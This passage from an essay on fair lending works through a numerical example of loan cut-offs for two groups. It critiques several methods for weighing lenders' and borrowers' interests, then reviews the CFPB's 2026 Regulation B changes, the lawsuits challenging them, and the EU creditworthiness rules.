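The proof that a profit-seeking lender does no active harm depends on the lender having a higher break-even point than the borrower. High enough interest reverses this. Suppose again that a default costs the lender the whole loan of 4 units. If the lender charges 2 units of interest, it breaks even at a two-thirds chance of repayment, the same as the borrower. If it charges 4 units, it breaks even at 50%. On average, a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying then earns the lender 0.8 units and loses 15 points. This adds a fourth zone, where the lender gains and the borrower loses, and it gives such a lender a reason to seek out people whom banks refuse.

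Payday lending in the UK grew quickly after 2008 by lending to such people. According to the University of Nottingham's *Cutting the cost of quick credit*, some loans had interest rates above 5,000%, and some borrowers were stuck with several loans at once and owed far more than they had borrowed. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, eventually intervened.

Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, matched 99% of the payday loans approved in the UK over two years to borrowers' credit files. They compared applicants just above lenders' approval cut-offs with those just below. The loans gave borrowers some relief at first and encouraged them to take on more credit. In the following months, they caused lasting increases in defaults and in the number of people exceeding their overdraft limits. Approval therefore appears to have harmed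 borrowers near the cut-off financially, even though lenders had judged the loans worth making.

Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, found another kind of harm at a high-cost lender in the UK. They used the lender's random assignment of applications to loan officers, which gave some applicants a better chance of approval because of who handled their case. For the average applicant, taking a loan immediately and permanently lowered their credit score, led to more defaults and made ordinary lenders less willing to lend to them. Other lenders treated the loan itself as a warning, before the borrower had missed a payment. People near the lender's cut-off, whose credit records were already poor, saw no change in their scores.

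Some of the evidence on payday loans is positive. In *Regulation on the Margin*, Anders and Skiba (2022) used limits on the size of online payday loans to compare customers who were offered different amounts. They found that these customers had very little access to other credit and that larger loans may have eased their credit problems. A cap on loan size could hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. The result concerns people who were already taking a payday loan, so it doesn't show that they were better off than with no loan.

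In the worked example, the low band's average gain of 7.5 points is relative to a refusal that changes nothing. Some refused applicants will borrow from a relative or wait. Others will go to a payday lender, and for them the ordinary loan could be worth much more than 7.5 points, even with a 30% chance of default.

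## Can the parties' interests be combined in one rule?

A loan to someone in the low band costs the lender half a unit on average and may do the borrower a lot of good. One way to decide whether to make such loans is to express everyone's gains and losses in the same units and add them up.

Moving from the single cut-off to equal approval rates adds 280 repaid loans and 120 defaults, and costs the lender 200 units. Suppose each additional repaid loan is worth v units to the borrower and the rest of society, and each default does the borrower h units of harm. The lender's own gains and losses are already in the 200. The change is worthwhile if

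280v − 120h > 200.

If h, the harm a default does to the borrower, is 1 unit, the same amount the lender earns on a repaid loan, v must be more than 320/280, or about 1.14. The table gives the threshold for other values of h and for the recession that doubles defaults. In that recession, the same 400 loans produce 160 repayments and 240 defaults, and the lender loses 800 units.

| Harm to the borrower from a default (h) | v must exceed, in a normal year | v must exceed, in the recession |
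|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 11.0 |

Two directors could accept the formula and still vote differently. One who thinks that v is 1.5 and h is 1 should support the loans, while one who agrees about v but thinks that h is 2 should oppose them.

The formula doesn't quite support equal approval rates, though. Everyone in the low band has the same chance of repaying, so every loan there is worth making on the same condition, that 0.7v − 0.3h is more than 0.5. If that holds for 400 people in group B's low band, it also holds for the other 100 and for the 100 in group A's. Stopping at 400 requires another reason, such as a shortage of capital or a belief that equal approval rates are valuable in themselves. The total also stays the same if taxpayers cover the 200 units, so the directors can't use it to decide who should pay.

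### A committee that votes on the weights

Goglin (2023), in *Proposition of an Utilitarianism and Fair Objective Function Building Method*, adds a term for fairness between groups and asks a committee to set the weights. Instead of prediction errors alone, the model would minimise

F × SEP + P × FPR + R × FNR.

SEP is the gap in error rates between the two groups. FPR is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, and FNR is the share of would-be repayers whom it refuses. The weights are

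F = V₀α₀, P = V₁α₁ + V₂α₂, R = V₃α₃ + V₄α₄.

Each V is the importance of an ethical value and each α is the severity of a consequence, on a scale from 0 to 1. In P, the first product covers the bank's loss from a default and the second covers the harm to the borrower. In R, the first product covers the interest the bank loses by refusing a good borrower and the second covers the refusal's effect on the applicant.

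Goglin planned to measure the borrower's side in money, to match the bank's expected profit, but gave this up because over-indebtedness can also lead to seized furniture, eviction and depression. In his method, representatives of the bank and of borrowers instead meet with a lawyer and an ethicist to discuss the consequences and choose a test of group fairness. Each member then answers a questionnaire on a numerical scale, and the model uses the average answers. Goglin had not yet tested the method on data.

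As a small test, suppose that in the worked example every V is 1 and F is also 1, its maximum. The committee rates a default at 0.8 for the bank and 0.6 for the borrower, and a wrongful refusal at 0.2 for the bank and 0.5 for the applicant. P is then 1.4 and R is 0.7. A lower total is better.

| | One cut-off for everybody | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in error rates (SEP) | 0.404 | 0.075 |
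| Would-be defaulters approved (FPR) | 0.419 | 0.806 |
| Would-be repayers refused (FNR) | 0.249 | 0.083 |
| Total if a default rates 0.6 for the borrower | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Total if a default rates 0.3 for the borrower | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The single cut-off wins with the first set of ratings, even though fairness between groups has its maximum weight. If the committee halves its rating of how much a default harms the borrower, equal approval rates win. The result therefore depends on that rating, and nobody has measured this harm, just as nobody has measured v and h.

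Committee members could also misread the ratings. The example has 310 would-be defaulters and 1,690 would-be repayers, so one more false approval raises FPR by 1/310, while one more false rejection raises FNR by only 1/1,690. If P and R are equal, the formula treats a false approval as about five and a half times as bad as a false rejection. Leaving the fairness term aside, it would approve only people with more than an 84.5% chance of repaying, which is stricter than the 80% the lender would choose for its own profit. A committee could vote for this rule believing that it treated the two mistakes equally.

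The fairness term is also flawed. In the printed formula, Goglin adds the two gaps in error rates before removing the minus sign, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Under the single cut-off, group A has more of its would-be defaulters approved and group B has more of its would-be repayers refused. These two large gaps give a score of only 0.04, against 0.07 for equal approval rates, so the single cut-off counts as the fairer rule. The table avoids this by measuring each gap separately.

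### Looking at the options before choosing

When a committee votes on how much weight to give each party's interests, it doesn't know which lending rule will result. *First-See-Then-Design* proposes that the parties instead look at what each rule would do and then choose one.

The method calculates three quantities for every rule. The first is the lender's expected profit. The second measures outcomes for applicants. For those in the German Credit Dataset, the researchers counted a repaid loan as 10 points, a default as −5, and a refusal as −1 if the person would have repaid and 0 otherwise, then averaged the points separately for women and men. The third measures how the points are distributed, as judged by a social planner who represents a regulator. An egalitarian planner wants the smallest gap between the two averages, and a Rawlsian planner wants the lower average to be as high as possible.

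The researchers then tried 100 cut-offs for each group, with different amounts of randomness, and recorded the lender's profit and the planner's rating each time. They discarded any rule if another did at least as well on both and better on one. The remaining rules form the Pareto front, from which the parties choose.

With separate rules for women and men, the lender could satisfy the Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Removing the gap completely, as the egalitarian planner wants, left the lender with less than 75%. The paper concludes that imposing a fairness requirement before looking at the trade-offs can be misleading, since two reasonable aims can reduce the lender's utility by such different amounts.

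The 98% depends heavily on the assumption that a default costs the lender only 1% of the loan, which makes risky approvals almost free. In the worked example, a default costs the whole loan, so the same points for applicants lead to a different result.

| Rule | Lender's surplus | Average points, A | Average points, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everybody | 750 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
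| Equal approval rates | 550 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Approve all of B, keep the cut-off for A | 500 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Approve everyone | 450 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Keep the cut-off for B, refuse 437 more people in A | 572 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |

The Rawlsian planner would most like to approve all of group B, which leaves the lender with 67% of its maximum surplus, not 98%.

The last row shows the rule that removes the gap at the lowest cost to the lender. The lender refuses everyone in group A's middle band and about 137 people in its high band, and nobody in group B gains anything. An egalitarian planner would consider this better than equal approval rates in every respect, because the gap is smaller and the lender earns more. The Pareto front for the lender and this planner would therefore leave out equal approval rates, and people choosing from it would never see that option.

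This happens because the front uses the planner's rating in place of the applicants themselves. The Rawlsian planner also overlooks some applicants, since approving group A's low band costs the lender 50 units and does nothing for the worse-off group. If the front instead listed the lender, group A and group B separately, it would exclude the last row, because the single cut-off is better for the lender and group A and no worse for group B. The other four rules would remain, and the directors would still have to choose between them.

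The paper also finds that randomness can improve the options. Suppose one rule gives group A four more points than group B on average, and another gives group B four more than group A. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which rule applies, both groups can expect the same number of points. When one rule had to serve both women and men and the planner was egalitarian, randomness nearly doubled a score for the range of trade-offs available, from 0.18 to 0.35, on the data used to choose the rules. On new applicants, the score rose only from 0.29 to 0.31. The prediction model also did worse on new people. It correctly classified 98% of the people it was trained on and 72% of new ones. Calling everybody in the dataset a good risk would be correct for about 70% of them.

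### Comparing models instead of passing tests

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, Lee and Floridi (2020) had already argued for treating fairness as a comparison between the available options. They trained five kinds of model on 100,000 US mortgage applications from 2011, half of them accepted and half denied. For each model, they plotted "financial inclusion", which is the expected value of the loans that a lender with $1 billion could make, along with the share of Black applicants the model would refuse.

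Some choices needed no weights because one model did better on both measures. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, refused Black applicants at a rate 10.7 percentage points lower than naive Bayes, a simpler statistical method. Its expected loan value was also about $55 million higher, equal to 368 typical mortgages.

The choice between a single decision tree and logistic regression was harder. The tree added about $15.6 million in loans, or 103 typical mortgages, but its refusal rate for Black applicants was 3.8 percentage points higher. Lee and Floridi let the lender decide whether the extra loans are worth the extra refusals. Their comparison is more useful to a lender than a report that both models failed a test, because it shows the consequences of choosing one over the other.

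The axes of such a chart need as much scrutiny as a committee's weights. The data didn't include repayments, so Lee and Floridi assumed that every accepted applicant had repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted. A model therefore scored well on financial inclusion by reproducing past lenders' decisions, including any refusals of applicants who would have repaid. The measure also counts a dollar lent to a rich household the same as a dollar lent to a poor one. It is close to what the lender wants, although its name suggests a public benefit. Lee and Floridi acknowledge that they considered only one lender's perspective and that policy would have to account for several stakeholders' aims.

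### Letting a formula find the compromise

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) include the bank, the applicant and a regulator from the start and use a formula to choose between their interests. Using records from Lending Club, they gave the bank three options: grant the loan, grant a smaller amount or refuse. The borrower might then repay in full, in part or not at all. Each party assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to each of the nine combinations. The bank's rewards depend on repayment, the applicant's on access to credit, and the regulator's on both financial stability and credit for vulnerable people.

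For each new applicant, a model predicts how likely each outcome is. Weighting each party's rewards by these probabilities gives its expected reward for each option. A compromise function then selects an option, for example the one with the highest total reward, the highest reward for the worst-off party, or the highest product of rewards. The product favours balanced results because one very low reward pulls it down.

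The reward functions can rank decisions differently, as a low-band applicant in the worked example shows. The table leaves out the regulator and the smaller loan for brevity. The bank's reward is scaled from 0 for a default to 1 for a repaid loan, so a refusal scores 0.8. The applicant's reward uses the points from the German data, rescaled the same way.

| | Approve | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
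| Bank's expected reward | 0.70 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| Applicant's expected reward | 0.70 | 0.29 | Approve |
| Total | 1.40 | 1.09 | Approve |
| Reward of the party that does worst | 0.70 | 0.29 | Approve |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.23 | Approve |
| Product of the gains compared with a refusal | −0.04 | 0 | Refuse |

The last function is the Nash bargaining solution, which measures each party's gain against what that party would get without an agreement. Here, no agreement means the loan is refused. The bank does better without the loan, so the solution is to refuse it, however much the applicant would gain. The other three functions approve the loan because they don't give the bank the option of refusing. Choosing a function therefore largely decides the dispute between the two directors.

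In the experiments, rules that used only the predictions or only one party's rewards matched the right decisions most often. The compromise functions came closer to equal approval rates between groups, although they were not designed to do so. Vineis and colleagues also tested more selfish rewards, in which the bank valued a loan only if it expected full repayment and the applicant wanted approval regardless. These rewards sharpened the conflict between performance and fairness and made the decisions more cautious. More training data improved the bank's profit and the share of loans granted in full more than it improved accuracy.

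These results, charted as averages over four runs, show that the method works mechanically, but not that its compromises would satisfy a bank, an applicant or a regulator, because none took part. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves, adding some random noise to imitate the variety of human preferences. They say that real participation or measurements of real effects would be better, and that rewards designed without either could misrepresent underprivileged people in particular.

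### Giving more weight to people who have less

The total in the table treats every gain alike, whoever receives it. A social welfare function, which turns everybody's well-being into a single number, can instead give more weight to gains for people who have little. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* recommends choosing the decisions that make such a number as high as possible. One well-known family, called alpha fairness, is

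W = Σ u^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where u is each person's well-being and α sets the strength of the priority for those with less. When α is 0, W is a plain total. When α is 1, the formula becomes the sum of the logarithms of u. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts.

Suppose a lender can make one more loan. It would take a better-off applicant from 10 to 15, or a deprived one from 5 to 8. A rule that maximises the total would give the loan to the better-off applicant, who would gain 5, while the deprived applicant would gain only 3. A rule that maximises the sum of the logarithms would give it to the deprived applicant, because log(8/5), or 0.47, is larger than log(15/10), or 0.41.

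Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, used this family to examine the usual tests. They fixed the number of people to be selected and worked out whom to select from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group under alpha fairness. In one scenario, where 60% of everyone was selected and the disadvantaged group gained somewhat less from selection, equal approval rates were the best policy when α was about 0.83. With α at 1, the most widely defended value, the disadvantaged group usually had the higher approval rate. Someone who gives real priority to people with less might therefore think equal approval rates do too little for the disadvantaged group.

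The result is different in another scenario, where a loan would leave a third of the disadvantaged group worse off, for example because they would default on a mortgage and be evicted. Alpha fairness does not select those people at any value of α. If the lender had to approve 80% of all applicants, no value of α would equalize the groups' approval rates. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings on loans that lower borrowers' credit scores.

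The earlier paper tested the approach on the German data, where an ordinary model classified 70% of applicants under 35 as good risks, compared with 82% of older ones. When the lender maximised the plain total, older applicants got a larger share of the money they asked for. Using logarithms made the two groups' shares more equal, but the lender granted a smaller share of the requested money overall. A loan's value to an applicant was calculated as its size times the chance of repayment, so a default brought the applicant no benefit but also no harm, as if h were zero.

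### Whose interests are in the weights?

A critic could say that all these methods hide a moral choice in a number. Goglin's formula, for example, counts the bank's losses as "social well-being", because they could threaten its financial stability, and the applicant's exclusion from credit as "individual well-being". Yet exclusion is also a social problem when a neighbourhood's residents can't borrow. A committee member who rates social well-being highly may be thinking of the public, not the bank's interest income.

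The bank's aim also influences what counts as good for applicants in a second experiment in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, although the bank is not on the list of parties. The experiment gives applicants a value of 0.75 for a loan they repay, 0.5 for a refusal when they would have defaulted, 0.25 for a refusal when they would have repaid, and 0 for a default. The paper gives correct predictions higher values partly because the bank wants to identify good borrowers reliably.

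The usual reply is that every lending rule contains such weights, whether or not anyone writes them down. A lender that uses the single cut-off acts as if 0.7v − 0.3h were no more than 0.5. If the weights are written down, an applicant or a regulator can dispute them. This is a good reply when the lender publishes the weights and their effects, such as the 84.5% cut-off that equal values of P and R produce. If the lender publishes only the committee's average ratings, an outsider would have trouble finding out whose interests prevailed.

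The result also depends on how the formula counts the parties. Suppose the formula uses logarithms and the lender's surplus falls from 750 units to 550. If the lender counts as one party, the fall subtracts log(750/550), or 0.31, from the total. If it counts as 1,000 equal shareholders who, to take an extreme case, own nothing else, the same fall subtracts 310. The lender's interests hardly matter in the first calculation, but in the second they could outweigh those of all 400 new borrowers.

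### Can anyone compare a shareholder's loss with an applicant's gain?

Rewards between 0 and 1 may not be comparable across people, because nobody can measure well-being directly and the zero and the one can mean different things to different people. In the table for the low-band applicant, approval lowers the bank's reward by 0.10 and raises the applicant's by 0.41. Suppose the applicant's scale also had to cover larger events in a household's life, such as losing a home or paying off a mortgage, and so became five times as wide. The loan would be worth as much to the applicant as before, but it would raise their reward by only 0.08, and the total would favour refusal.

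Choosing a point on a Pareto front still requires this comparison. Anyone who chooses equal approval rates over the single cut-off has decided that the good done by the loans is worth at least 200 units of the lender's money. *First-See-Then-Design* also reports that its main patterns held when women gained more than men from a repaid loan. This supports its conclusions about the shape of the trade-offs, but not any particular exchange between a lender and an applicant.

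However, the directors may not need precise numbers to decide. If they agree that v is between 2.5 and 5 and h is between 1 and 3, they can make the loans in a normal year, because even if h is 3, v only needs to be just above 2. If v could be between 1 and 3, finding out more about what happens to borrowers would help them more than arguing about the formula. The comparison also leaves out whether the lender has a moral claim to the 200 units, because a total counts a loss the same whether or not someone was entitled to the money.

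### Missing parties and strategic votes

Goglin's committee does not include depositors or taxpayers. It represents borrowers, but someone who repaid a car loan last year may see default quite differently from someone whose furniture was seized. The 100 low-band applicants in group A might also lack a representative, because that group mostly does well.

The method used by Vineis and colleagues can take any number of parties, so a committee could have more seats. But if it averages its votes, a party's influence depends on how many seats it has, not on how much it stands to lose. Two bank representatives would have twice the influence of one, though the bank's losses would be the same.

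Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose that four committee members all honestly rate the harm of a default to the borrower at 0.3. With the other ratings used earlier, equal approval rates win. If the bank's representative prefers the single cut-off and overstates the harm by changing that rating to 1, the average rises to 0.475 and the single cut-off wins. Using the median rating would prevent this, since it would stay at 0.3. Vineis and colleagues assume that the preferences behind their rewards are honest, and leave strategic behaviour to future work.

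### A compromise that fails every test

The two directors might compromise by lending to 200 people in group B's low band instead of 400. The lender's surplus would be 650 units. Approval rates would be 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and default rates would be 8.3% and 16.4%. Among people who would repay, the lender would approve 92.2% in A and 73.6% in B. This rule fails all three tests and costs the lender 100 units, and the lender still refuses 300 people in group B's low band. The formula with v and h wouldn't justify the compromise either, because if one of these loans is worth making, all of them are.

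A defender could reply that people often accept settlements none of them would have designed. The lender may prefer losing 100 units to losing 200, and applicants may prefer 200 loans to none. Both sides then have a reason to make the deal, but the lender can walk away more easily than the applicants. Applicants whom every other bank has refused would probably accept 50 loans if that were the only offer, so their agreement wouldn't show that they thought it was fair.

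## Whose fairness does the law protect?

An applicant rejected by every bank has little bargaining power, but may be able to complain to a court or a regulator. Whether the complaint succeeds depends partly on which party the law protects, and this differs between credit laws.

The main US law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. The CFPB changed that regulation substantially in 2026. According to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), Congress passed the Act in 1974 so that lenders would "make credit available with fairness, impartiality, and without discrimination" by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Act's stated purpose is to make credit equally available to "credit-worthy customers", and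 it gives nobody a right to a loan they are unlikely to repay.

### The lender's business defence

A lender breaks the Act if it treats applicants differently because of their race or another protected trait. Until July 2026, Regulation B said that a lender could also break the Act if a neutral policy disproportionately harmed a protected group. This is known as disparate impact, or the "effects test" in the regulation. The lender had a defence if the policy met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful policy could reasonably meet that need just as well.

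Suppose groups A and B in the worked example are two races. The single cut-off approves 90% of A and 50% of B, so applicants in B could have challenged it. The lender would have answered that equalising approval rates would cost it 200 units and therefore meet its need less well than the single cut-off. This defence would probably have succeeded, and the lender would still have refused loans to 350 people in B who would have repaid.

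The effects test could do more for the middle band. A cautious lender might approve only the high band, which is 60% of A and 20% of B, and earn 600 units. Lowering the cut-off to 80% would increase its earnings to 750 units and raise B's approval rate from a third of A's to more than half. The lender would have had trouble explaining why it needed the stricter rule. It could still have argued that the stricter rule was safer, because in the recession that doubles defaults, it would earn 400 units under that rule and only 100 under the 80% cut-off.

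### Does discrimination require intent?

The CFPB published its new rule on April 22, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, says it took effect on July 21. Regulation B now says that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the rule, a neutral policy is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that trait.

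The main argument for this change is that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and does not mention effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, does include disparate impact, relying heavily on that law's wording about the consequences of actions. The Court has never decided the question for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB also worries that lenders afraid of unequal results will start considering race when they design their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent.

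Opponents reply that Congress made its intentions clear. A Senate report on the 1976 law said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and regulators had read the credit law that way since 1977. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision also covered a second provision of the Fair Housing Act, which has no wording about effects and resembles the credit law. The CFPB answers that an exemption for property appraisers in the same section makes sense only if the section covers neutral practices, and that the credit law contains nothing comparable.

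Opponents of the CFPB's view think the text of the credit law supports liability for disparate impact. When a court sets punitive damages under the law, it must consider how far the lender's violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB takes this to mean degrees of intent, and counts reckless disregard for the law as one of them. That reading is rather strained, but a clause about damages is also weak support for a whole type of liability. Two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis, that the law covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed that it does without deciding.

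The CFPB accepts that courts ultimately decide what a statute means. An applicant could therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act and ask a judge to reject the regulation's interpretation.

Automated lending makes intent harder to prove. If a model refuses most applicants from one group because of some pattern in their spending, there may be no one whose intent an applicant could prove. Many commenters on the rule made this point. The CFPB replied that liability for unequal results burdens AI developers and could hold back models that would give more people credit. Both could be right, since a lender that stops testing its models for unequal results may adopt a better model sooner but also fail to notice a bad one.

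The CFPB expects lenders to save money on testing, examinations and lawsuits, after a one-off cost of at most about $5,600 to $9,600 each. It accepts that some consumers may face more refusals or higher prices and lose a way to seek redress. It couldn't quantify the savings or the harm, but thinks the harm will be limited because the Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply. One commenter pointed out that if those laws make lenders keep testing, lenders won't save much either. The CFPB replied that lenders might change little but would still benefit, for example from cheaper examinations.

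Those other laws also need someone to enforce them. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law. That leaves more of the enforcement to states and to applicants who can afford a lawyer.

### People who never apply

A lender can avoid having to refuse deprived people by discouraging them from applying. Regulation B has forbidden lenders to discourage applicants since 1975, and its official commentary used to cover a lender's "acts or practices" as well as its statements. The new rule covers only words and images, and only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait.

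Under the new rule, a decision to open no branches and run no advertisements in Black neighbourhoods no longer counts as discouragement, though a sign offering credit only to people under 65 is still unlawful. The CFPB argues that the old rule restricted lenders' speech and could make it risky to advertise to one group, even one with little access to credit. It reasons that an advertisement inviting one group to apply can't discourage people who never saw it. That is a fair point about advertisements, but it doesn't explain why a missing branch should be harmless to the people who would have used it.

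People who never applied have little power to complain, because only an "aggrieved applicant" can bring a private lawsuit under the Act. They mostly depend on the government. They also don't appear as refusals in the mortgage data that lenders report. One commenter warned that this rewards a lender for turning people away before they fill in a form.

The Community Reinvestment Act comes closer to protecting them, because it deals with whole communities. The lending it encourages must be "consistent with the safe and sound operation" of the banks. This protects depositors and means the Act doesn't require a bank to make loans that would leave it insolvent. People still argue about whether the Act led to risky loans. Applicants can't use it to demand a loan, but residents can tell regulators that a bank is neglecting them, and the regulators decide what to do.

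The CFPB relies on the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) to limit the harm if banks close branches, but the law doesn't cover lenders that take no deposits. Regulators are also undoing the most recent update to the CRA's rules, according to Law360's *Fed Nears CRA Rule Repeal As FDIC, OCC Exit 5th Circ. Fight*.

### Are separate cut-offs lawful?

Several proposals for closing gaps between groups, such as lending to 400 low-band applicants in group B, need different cut-offs for different groups. If B is a race or a sex, an ordinary US lender can't lawfully do this. Age is the only protected trait that Regulation B's official commentary lets a statistically sound credit score use as a variable, and the score can't count old age against anyone. Leaving race out of the score wouldn't make different cut-offs lawful, because the lender would still be using race to choose the cut-off.

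The answer is different if group B consists of people with low incomes. Low income is not a protected trait under the Act, although receiving income from public assistance is. A lower cut-off for poorer applicants therefore doesn't in itself break the Act.

Neighbourhoods are an intermediate case. Meursault and colleagues closed the gap in access by lowering the cut-off for people in lower-income areas. Lenders asked the CFPB whether programs for such areas, or for mostly minority areas, would remain lawful. The agency confirmed that a program needs no special exemption if it is open to applicants of every race and sex in the area and the choice of area is not a proxy or pretext.

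A lower cut-off for poor neighbourhoods is probably lawful on that basis. A lower cut-off for neighbourhoods that a lender picks by racial make-up is riskier, because the new wording forbids proxies meant to help a group as well as those meant to harm it. The lender's reasons could matter a great deal. If the director who favours the policy writes in an email that its purpose is to approve more Black applicants, a refused white applicant could use that email in court. The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages.

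### Programs for people who would otherwise be refused

In 1976 Congress made an exception for special purpose credit programs, in which a lender could require borrowers to have a protected trait in common, such as race, in order to meet a "special social need". The new rule leaves for-profit lenders little of this exception.

| Question | Before July 21, 2026 | Since July 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
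| Can the program select by race, colour, national origin or sex? | Yes | No |
| Can it select by religion, marital status, age or public assistance income? | Yes | Only under strict conditions |
| Whom can it serve? | People who probably wouldn't get the credit, or would get it on worse terms | People who wouldn't get the credit at all |
| What must the lender show? | A written plan naming the group and the lending standards | Also evidence of need, and proof for each borrower when the program selects by a protected trait |

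The last condition is very hard to meet. The lender must provide evidence that, without the program, each borrower would have been refused because of the trait. Refusing someone because of their religion is illegal, so a lender with a program for a religious group would have to document that it would otherwise break the law. Consumer groups told the CFPB that no lender would sign such a statement. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) concludes that the rule practically eliminates these programs for profit-seeking lenders.

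Non-profit organisations can still run programs for their members or for economically disadvantaged people, and lenders can still run programs that a law expressly authorises. But the CFPB extends the ban to any program in which a for-profit lender takes part, and a charity that needs a bank's money may find it hard to avoid involving such a lender.

Regulators then withdrew the advice that had encouraged lenders to set up these programs. In June, PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reported that the CFPB had rescinded its guidance. The agency called the guidance "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. On August 25, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement in favour of the programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had already ended their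 programs by then (Place, 2026, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*).

The CFPB objects on moral grounds that a program which selects by race discriminates against everyone it leaves out. In the worked example, the 100 low-band applicants in group A could make this complaint. The Act protects "any applicant", not only members of groups that lenders used to exclude. The CFPB also cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions and a 2025 decision that civil rights law protects members of majority groups on the same terms as anyone else. It adds that a lender can reach disadvantaged people by selecting for disadvantage directly.

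Supporters answer that Congress considered this and allowed the programs anyway. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection restrains the government, not private banks. They also say that the original exclusion was by race, so a remedy that ignores race will miss some of the people it harmed. One commenter on the rule wrote that only 2% of the $120 billion in new housing that the federal government subsidised between 1934 and 1962 went to non-white Americans. On this view, a poor white applicant and a poor Black applicant with the same score may have different claims, because the government helped one family buy a house and prevented the other from doing so.

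Part of the CFPB's reply is weak. It argues that race-based programs are unnecessary because the law already forbids lenders to refuse people for their race. But Congress banned racial discrimination in credit and created the exception for these programs in the same law, so it evidently didn't think the ban made them unnecessary. The agency's better point is that 50 years of enforcement have changed the market. Bhutta and colleagues give this some support, as they found that risk explained all but about two percentage points of the racial gap in mortgage denials. The larger part of the gap, which comes from differences in credit records and wealth, remains, and the two sides disagree about whether a lender may use race to address it.

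The dispute concerns a small share of US lending. In 2023, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, acquired about 15,000 loans from special purpose programs, or 0.8% of their total. One commenter counted 57,282 such loans between 2022 and 2024, with subsidies of $81.9 million, or about $1,430 a loan. Wells Fargo set aside $150 million in 2022 to lower mortgage rates for Black customers. The CFPB calls this small beside the $38 billion in mortgages the bank made in 2024, but that compares a subsidy with the full value of loans. At $5,000 each, the $150 million would have helped 30,000 households.

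By these numbers, few borrowers will lose a program, and few people outside the programs will find credit easier to get when they close, which limits the force of both complaints. An excluded applicant could still reasonably say that refusing someone for their race is wrong however rarely it happens, and the programs' supporters say the same about discrimination against Black applicants.

### The lawsuits

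Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked federal courts to strike down the CFPB's rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first on May 27, 2026, in Washington, D.C. The other plaintiffs in that case include BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders test their models for discrimination and so have a business interest in the effects test. According to Relman Colfax (2026), a civil rights law firm, the plaintiffs argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority, ignored evidence and skipped a required study of the effects on small businesses. The CFPB says it didn't need the study because the rule won't have a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses.

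The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit on October 29 in Massachusetts. They challenge the rule's treatment of disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose programs. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) notes that the homeownership gap between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. The gap is good evidence of a lasting disadvantage, but much weaker evidence that lenders' present policies cause it.

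The press release also cites an estimate that financial institutions would gain $2 billion a year in revenue if Black customers had the same access to their products as white customers. The estimate may help the other side. An industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers, whatever their race, and it could argue that lenders don't need a law to make them pursue this revenue. One answer is that lenders have to look for these customers before they can profit from them, and the effects test gave them a reason to do so.

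### When the law requires a refusal

US fair lending law mostly treats a refusal as a possible harm to the applicant. The European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also treats it as a form of protection. Lenders must assess, "in the interest of the consumer", whether applicants can repay, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the loan's terms. Member states have had to apply the directive through national law since November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. A separate EU directive and US law have similar rules for mortgages.

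The duty can override a lender's judgement. Suppose a lender charges 6 units of interest on a loan of 4 and loses the whole 4 if the borrower defaults. Lending to an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying would earn the lender half a unit on average, but it would have to refuse them because they probably won't repay. The directive also requires member states to prevent excessive charges, for instance by capping interest rates, so this lender might not have been allowed to offer the loan at all.

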